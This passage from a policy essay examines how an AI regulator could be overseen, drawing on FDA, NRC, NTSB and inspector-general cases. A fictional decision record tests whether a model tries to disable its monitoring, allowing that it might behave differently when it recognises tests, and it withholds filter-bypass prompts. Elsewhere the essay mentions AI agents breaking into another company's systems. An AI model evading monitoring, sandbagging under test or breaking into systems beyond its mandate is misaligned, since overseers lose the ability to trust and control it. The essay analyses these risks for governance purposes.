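Research offers only limited support for the idea that openness restores public trust, though officials often promise that it will, as the FDA did with its refusal letters. In a 2017 review of 187 studies of government transparency, Maria Cucciniello, Gregory Porumbescu and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen found fairly consistent evidence that transparency reduces corruption and improves financial management, but mixed results on trust. In a 2013 experiment in the Netherlands and South Korea, Grimmelikhuijsen and other colleagues found that giving people more information about government had small effects on trust, some of them negative.

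Explaining a decision does more to win public acceptance than general openness does. In a 2014 experiment, Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues found that people accepted fictional decisions about schools more readily when officials explained them carefully afterward, even if the officials had made them behind closed doors. Opening the meeting increased acceptance only when the participants debated unusually well. This suggests that an AI agency should put more effort into its written reasons than into broadcasting its meetings. But in another experiment that year, de Fine Licht found that transparency helped less when a decision traded off human lives, as many decisions about AI would.

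Honesty about bad news can have a short-term downside. In 2021 Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues reported experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, in which clear information about a covid vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but more trusting of health authorities. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found in 2020 that giving a numerical range around an estimate lowered trust only slightly, while vague wording about uncertainty lowered it more. A regulator should therefore publish numerical ranges with its estimates.

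None of these studies involved an AI regulator, and most measured reactions to a short text that participants had just read. Few citizens will read a decision record. Most will hear about it from journalists, researchers and advocacy groups, whose opinion of the agency will depend partly on whether its reasons hold up when checked. Trust in the agency ought to fall if a record shows that a decision was careless.

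### A record for a fictional model

The agency could publish a one-page record on the day of each decision and its reviewers' full reports within 30 days. The company, people, model and numbers in this example are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and developer | Tamarisk 2, Northfold AI |
| Decision, April 6, 2028 | Limited release to 5,000 monitored users. General release refused for now. |
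| Test applied | The evidence must rule out, with 95 percent confidence, that the model raises novices' success on a harmless biology planning task by more than 10 percentage points. |
| Evidence | With the model, 14 of 100 novices succeeded. With only the internet, 11 of 100 did. In 300 separate runs, the model never tried to disable its monitoring. |
| Uncertainty | The increase is 3 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −6 to +12. The true rate of attempts to disable monitoring could be as high as 1 percent, or higher if the model recognized the tests. |
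| Assessor | Calder Institute. The agency assigned it and paid it from a common fund. A second team repeated a fifth of the monitoring tests and got consistent results. |
| Conditions | Northfold must review all biology requests that its filter flags and report any successful bypass within 72 hours. |
| Dissent | R. Osei, statistician, would have allowed general release because the most likely effect is small. L. Brandt, biologist, would have refused any release because the trial included no trained scientists. |
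| Redactions | Prompts that got past the filter: they would help attackers; review on July 6, 2028. Composition of the training data: trade secret; review on April 6, 2029. The appeal panel has both. |
| Appeal deadline | Northfold: April 10, 2028. Anyone else: June 5, 2028. |

A reader can check the central calculation. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.14 × 0.86 / 100 + 0.11 × 0.89 / 100) ≈ 0.047,

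or 4.7 percentage points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 times that far on either side of the 3-point estimate, so its upper end is about 12 points. This is above the limit of 10, which is why the agency refused general release even though the measured effect was small.

Northfold can also work out that if it repeated the trial with 200 people in each group and got the same success rates, the upper end would fall to about 9.5 points and the model would pass. Other developers would learn how large a trial to plan. An attacker would learn that the model gave novices little measurable help, but would not see the task or the prompts. On July 6 the agency would have to release the prompts or publish a new reason for withholding them.

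## Who checks the agency

An appeal can correct one bad decision, and a published record can expose it. But an agency may repeat a mistake that no single file reveals, such as relying too often on companies' own risk estimates. To find such a pattern, somebody has to read the agency's internal papers across many cases.

### Inspectors general and the Davis-Besse reactor

An inspector general works inside a federal agency, audits and investigates it, and reports to both its head and Congress. Congress created the first of these offices in 1978 and added one at the NRC in 1988. In fiscal 2003, the NRC's inspector general received $6.8 million of the agency's $578 million budget, or about 1.2 percent, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the U.S. Congress*.

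Its best-known inquiry concerned Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where acid had nearly eaten through the reactor's lid. In August 2001, after cracked tubes turned up at another plant, the NRC asked owners of vulnerable reactors to inspect theirs by December 31 or justify waiting. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then accepted a February 16 shutdown instead. Workers found the hole in the lid three weeks after the shutdown.

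The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, complained to the inspector general, whose investigators could read the draft order and question the officials involved. They concluded in December 2002 that the agency had delayed "in large part" to spare FirstEnergy money. They also found that staff had been reluctant to act without absolute proof of a problem and had not documented their reasons.

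The commissioners accepted only the criticism about documentation. In *Report on NRC’s Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, called the other findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". Staff had not known about the corrosion when they agreed to the delay, and the cracks in the tubes turned out to be within the range they had predicted. An inspector general can only make recommendations, so the matter might have ended there.

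But members of Congress had also asked their own auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to investigate. For *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the auditors read internal emails and briefing slides and hired three engineering professors to check the NRC's risk estimate. The professors thought the estimate was too low and so uncertain that its value was questionable. Even this estimate exceeded the risk the NRC generally accepted.

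The NRC initially rejected two of GAO's five recommendations, one on detecting safety problems earlier and the other on guidance for shutting down a plant, but it later acted on both. By the end of 2005 it had a procedure for making and documenting urgent decisions, and in 2006 it added safety culture to its oversight of plants. GAO eventually closed all five recommendations as implemented, but that doesn't show that the new procedures work.

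An AI regulator in the Commerce Department would come under that department's inspector general. The inspector general's office would need security clearances and staff who could rerun a model evaluation. It might have to hire that staff from the same small group of organizations that assess developers.

### Congress and the approval of Aduhelm

Two House committees opened an investigation into the FDA's June 2021 approval of aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, 18 days after the decision. None of the agency's outside advisers had voted to recommend ordinary approval, and several resigned after the FDA approved the drug anyway.

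*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce, draws on an 18-month staff investigation and more than 500,000 pages from the FDA and the drug's manufacturer, Biogen. It counts at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in a year. The true total is unknown because the FDA kept no clear record of informal contacts. The agency and the company also wrote the briefing document for the FDA's advisers together, and FDA staff once asked Biogen to move a paragraph the agency had drafted into the company's own section. The FDA considered ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to accelerated approval, which can rely on an indirect sign of benefit, and approved the drug after three weeks of review on that basis.

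The FDA answered that frequent contact with companies is part of its job (Fortune, 2022). That is reasonable, but it does not explain the missing records. An AI agency that prefers to settle problems by talking to developers should have to log every substantive conversation.

The report's effect is hard to judge because Congress had already passed reforms of accelerated approval, which became law on December 29, 2022, as the report came out. BioPharma Dive reported that the reforms included a council of FDA officials to make accelerated approvals more consistent. But the FDA's new powers are discretionary, according to MPR News' *FDA has new leverage over companies looking for a quicker drug approval* (2023).

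The health department's inspector general then reviewed 24 drugs that had received accelerated approval to look for a wider pattern. The resulting report, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, describes problems with three of them, which the FDA had approved despite concerns from its own reviewers or advisers. The inspector general asked the FDA to define when staff must consult the new council. The FDA refused, and in May 2026 the inspector general closed that recommendation as unimplemented. The FDA did agree to keep better records of its meetings with companies.

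The HHS inspector general's office said at the start of its *Review of the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* that it would not judge whether any approval was scientifically appropriate. This kind of audit can find a missing file or a skipped step, but it can miss a wrong conclusion that officials reached by following the correct procedure.

### Why accident investigators stand apart

The aviation regulator may share the blame for a plane crash. Congress therefore moved the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) out of the Transportation Department in 1974, reasoning that no agency could investigate properly unless it was "totally separate and independent", according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*.

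On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated, can examine wreckage, demand records and question witnesses, including staff of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Within six weeks, the board reported that helicopters and airplanes had come close to each other near the airport more than 15,000 times since late 2021. The FAA had the data but had not acted on the pattern. After the board's urgent recommendation, the FAA restricted helicopter traffic there.

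The board made 50 recommendations but could not enforce any of them. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, called a House bill on the subject "watered-down" in February 2026, according to AM 590 The Answer's *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down'*. In July she was still urging Congress to end a standoff over competing bills (Shepardson 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*). Over the long run, recipients have carried out 82 percent of the recommendations the board has closed, though well over 2,000 remained open by 2024.

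AI has no such investigator. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI took five days from Hugging Face's disclosure to reveal that its models were responsible, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). As far as they know, outsiders examined the incident only with OpenAI's consent. The federal body they want, as summarized in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, could compel documents and testimony and hire outside experts such as METR. Clear triggers would open an investigation, which would be limited to the incident, and the law would protect some confidential information.

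Investigators would also need developers to preserve evidence until they arrive. In October 2026, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did and report near misses. But *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a frank report can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Aviation law reduces this problem by barring the board's accident reports from lawsuits for damages. Pilots can also report near misses in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. An AI law could include both protections.

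An investigative body that is independent of the regulator may still depend on industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* reports the criticism that the NTSB relies heavily on experts from companies with an interest in the outcome. AI investigators would also need a developer's engineers to explain its systems, so they should have their own specialists check the explanations.

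Some proposals would have the same agency receive incident reports and respond to them. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), for example, would have AI providers promptly notify a government agency, which would then act to contain the incident. One agency can respond faster than two, but it should not be the only body that later investigates whether its response, or its earlier approval of the model, was at fault.

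A bipartisan bill in November 2026 proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). A board created by statute would be harder to close than the government's earlier board for cyber incidents, which was set up under an executive order. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed that board's members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American phone companies.

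### Peer review by other countries' regulators

Since 2006 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has organized missions in which senior regulators from several countries examine another country's nuclear regulator. They come at the host government's invitation, usually for about two weeks. They read the country's laws and the regulator's procedures, interview staff, watch inspections and compare what they find with the IAEA's safety standards.

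Japan's experience shows both the value and the limits of outside review. In 2007 a review mission said Japan should clarify the roles of its nuclear safety agency and a separate safety commission. There was no follow-up mission before the Fukushima accident in 2011. In 2016 another team told Japan's new regulator that its inspection system was too rigid and that inspectors needed free access to plants. Parliament changed the law the next year, and the new inspection system began in 2020. The reviewers could not force the government to act in either case, but the government in 2016 wanted a better regulator and could use their report to argue for one.

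EU law requires member states to arrange a peer review of their nuclear regulators at least every ten years. AI regulators could review each other too, but they have no detailed international standards to compare themselves with. A first review could examine simpler matters, such as conflicts of interest, record-keeping and how officials handle dissent, none of which would require access to classified tests.

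### Staff who disagree

Meserve's defense of the Davis-Besse decision relied on the claim that the expert staff had unanimously seen no significant safety concern. Six weeks later, Long (2003), an NRC risk analyst, disputed this to the commissioners in *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency’s Decision*. Long explained that a manager had asked for a show of hands at a meeting where managers outnumbered technical reviewers, and that Long and two others had wanted to order the shutdown. Everyone agreed that the plant was unlikely to eject a nozzle, one of the tubes through the reactor lid, before mid-February, but Long did not accept that this meant there was no significant safety concern.

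Long also pointed out that the risk estimate had covered only 65 of the 69 nozzles. It left out the one that turned out to have the most dangerous kind of crack and the two where acid had eaten into the lid.

For more than forty years, NRC employees have been able to file a "differing professional opinion" when they think a decision is wrong. A small panel of people who did not work on the matter examines the opinion, and the employee can suggest one of the panel's members. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal to a more senior official.

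The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a mixed record of handling safety objections from its own staff. In the early 1990s Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, objected to letting plants run with cracked tubes in their steam generators. About a decade later, in 2001, outside advisers agreed that some of his concerns had merit. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at California's Diablo Canyon plant, argued that the plant should close until its owner proved it could survive earthquakes on nearby faults. The NRC rejected his argument the following year. In 2016 seven NRC engineers raised an electrical flaw through the public petition process instead of objecting internally, perhaps because a petition requires a public answer.

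A procedure also helps only if people dare to use it. In a 2002 survey, only 53 percent of NRC employees thought it was safe to speak up, according to Public Citizen's *NRC Should Revoke FirstEnergy’s License for Davis-Besse Reactor*. An AI agency could have specialists write down their views before a meeting, so that they do not have to object in front of their managers. It could also tell the inspector general when managers repeatedly overrule the same team.

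Current AI laws mainly protect whistleblowers who work for developers. California's SB 53 bars retaliation against employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks if they report a serious danger, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The retaliation ban does not cover contractors or most other staff. In the EU, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. US federal officials have their own whistleblower law, but it depends partly on the Office of Special Counsel, whose head Trump dismissed in February 2025.

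### Measures that mislead

Congress will want numbers that show whether an AI agency is doing well. Review time is the easiest to measure, but officials who must meet a target may hurry difficult cases, as the FDA may have done before its deadlines. The NRC's inspector general thought the delayed shutdown of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant was consistent with the agency's performance goal of reducing unnecessary burdens on companies. Richard Meserve, then the NRC's chairman, denied that this goal had outweighed safety.

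A good rating can lead a regulator to miss a company's problems. GAO found that while the corrosion was probably spreading, the NRC inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer. If an AI agency let developers with good records skip tests, it would also be less likely to learn that a record was wrong.

A count of refusals is ambiguous too. A low number could mean that developers prepare well, that they withdraw weak applications early, or that the regulator approves everything. Harms averted would be the best measure, but nobody can count them.

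A second team could instead re-examine a random sample of past decisions, including refusals. The sample has to be random to show how common mistakes are. The health department's inspector general chose 10 of the 24 drugs because people had raised concerns about them and only 14 at random (AJMC, 2025), so three in 24 is not an estimate of the FDA's overall error rate. The sample also needs to be fairly large. If reviewers found no serious mistakes in 60 decisions, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be about 5 percent (3/60), and an AI agency might take more than a year to make 60 decisions.

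### Scheduled reviews and expiry dates

Most inquiries start after something has gone wrong, but a statute can also require one at a fixed time. The FDA's fee law provides a regular occasion because Congress must renew it every five years. When the inspector general announced the review of accelerated approvals in August 2021, Citeline's *Beyond Aduhelm* noted that the review's findings would come too late for the 2022 renewal, and they came out in January 2025. An AI statute should make the audit due at least six months before Congress votes on renewal.

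A sunset clause goes further and ends a power unless Congress renews it. This forces legislators to look at the agency, but it also lets a few of them end a safety rule by blocking its renewal. In July 2023 one senator blocked a quick vote to extend a program for protecting chemical plants from terrorists, so the Department of Homeland Security lost its authority to inspect more than 3,000 sites, although most legislators had supported the program.

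A lapse in the agency's powers is more dangerous for AI because a developer could time a release for the gap. Congress could let an emergency power expire but allow the agency to keep existing orders in force for, say, six months while Congress debates renewal. For ordinary testing and reporting duties, a compulsory review without an expiry date seems safer.

### Whether overseers make an agency timid

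One objection to this oversight is that officials who expect an investigation after every mistake will stop making decisions. Overseers usually investigate after a visible disaster, and hardly anyone investigates why a safe product reached the public late. Meserve complained of "Monday-morning quarterbacking" by people who knew about corrosion that the staff had been unaware of. Officials who expect such criticism may give too little weight to the harm caused by delay, as the cautious agency in the earlier calculation did.

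Nuclear licensing offers some support for this. NuScale says it spent more than $500 million preparing its application for a small reactor design. It applied at the end of 2016, and the NRC issued the final certification in January 2023. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took about four years to license and then cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate.

But these figures do not separate the effect of overseers from the effects of safety rules, new technology or poor management. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that "soft" costs such as supervising workers accounted for more than half of the rise in American nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987. They attributed only part of the later increase in the cost of containment buildings to safety regulation.

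The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can also work faster under the same overseers. In December 2025 it finished its safety review of TerraPower's proposed reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, instead of the 27 it had planned. The comparison with NuScale is rough, because TerraPower was asking only for permission to build and the White House was pressing for speed. At Davis-Besse, the NRC's timidity had helped the company, because staff hesitated to order a shutdown without proof.

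The objection is a good reason for overseers to examine delays and refusals as well as approvals, and to judge officials on what they could have known at the time. GAO already does some of this. In 2023 it urged the NRC to prepare better for licensing advanced reactors. Congress could also prevent several bodies from investigating the same incident at once, as Arnold and Llerena suggest.

### Who can dismiss the overseers

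Many of these checks depend on the same politicians who control the agency.

| Check | Who starts it | Who can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | The office itself, often after a complaint | The president, by dismissing the inspector general |
| GAO audit | Congress, or GAO itself | Congress, through its budget |
| Congressional inquiry | Usually a committee chair | The majority party |
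| NTSB-style board | The board, after an accident | The president, through dismissals, and Congress, through its budget |
| Peer review | The host government | The host government |
| Staff dissent | An employee | The agency's managers |

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the one who oversaw the FDA, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons the law required. A federal judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the officials, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again. In May 2025 he also dismissed the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown. After *Slaughter*, Congress may be unable to protect members of a board like the NTSB from removal.

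GAO is better protected from the president, since its head serves for 15 years and only Congress can begin a removal. But Congress can punish GAO by cutting its budget. In 2025, after GAO found that the administration had illegally withheld money, House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half, though Congress left it unchanged. An election can end a congressional inquiry, and the Aduhelm report came out five days before party control of the House changed.

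An AI statute should give GAO a standing duty to audit the agency, with access to classified evaluations and enough money to hire technical staff. This duty would rely on *Slaughter* still allowing for bodies that help Congress with its own work. The audits would help least when one party controls both the White House and Congress and neither wants bad news.

Advocacy groups are harder to silence. A complaint from the Union of Concerned Scientists led to the Davis-Besse inquiry, and letters from Public Citizen prompted the FDA's first internal review of its dealings with Biogen. But neither group could order anyone to hand over documents, and both relied on information the agencies had already made public.
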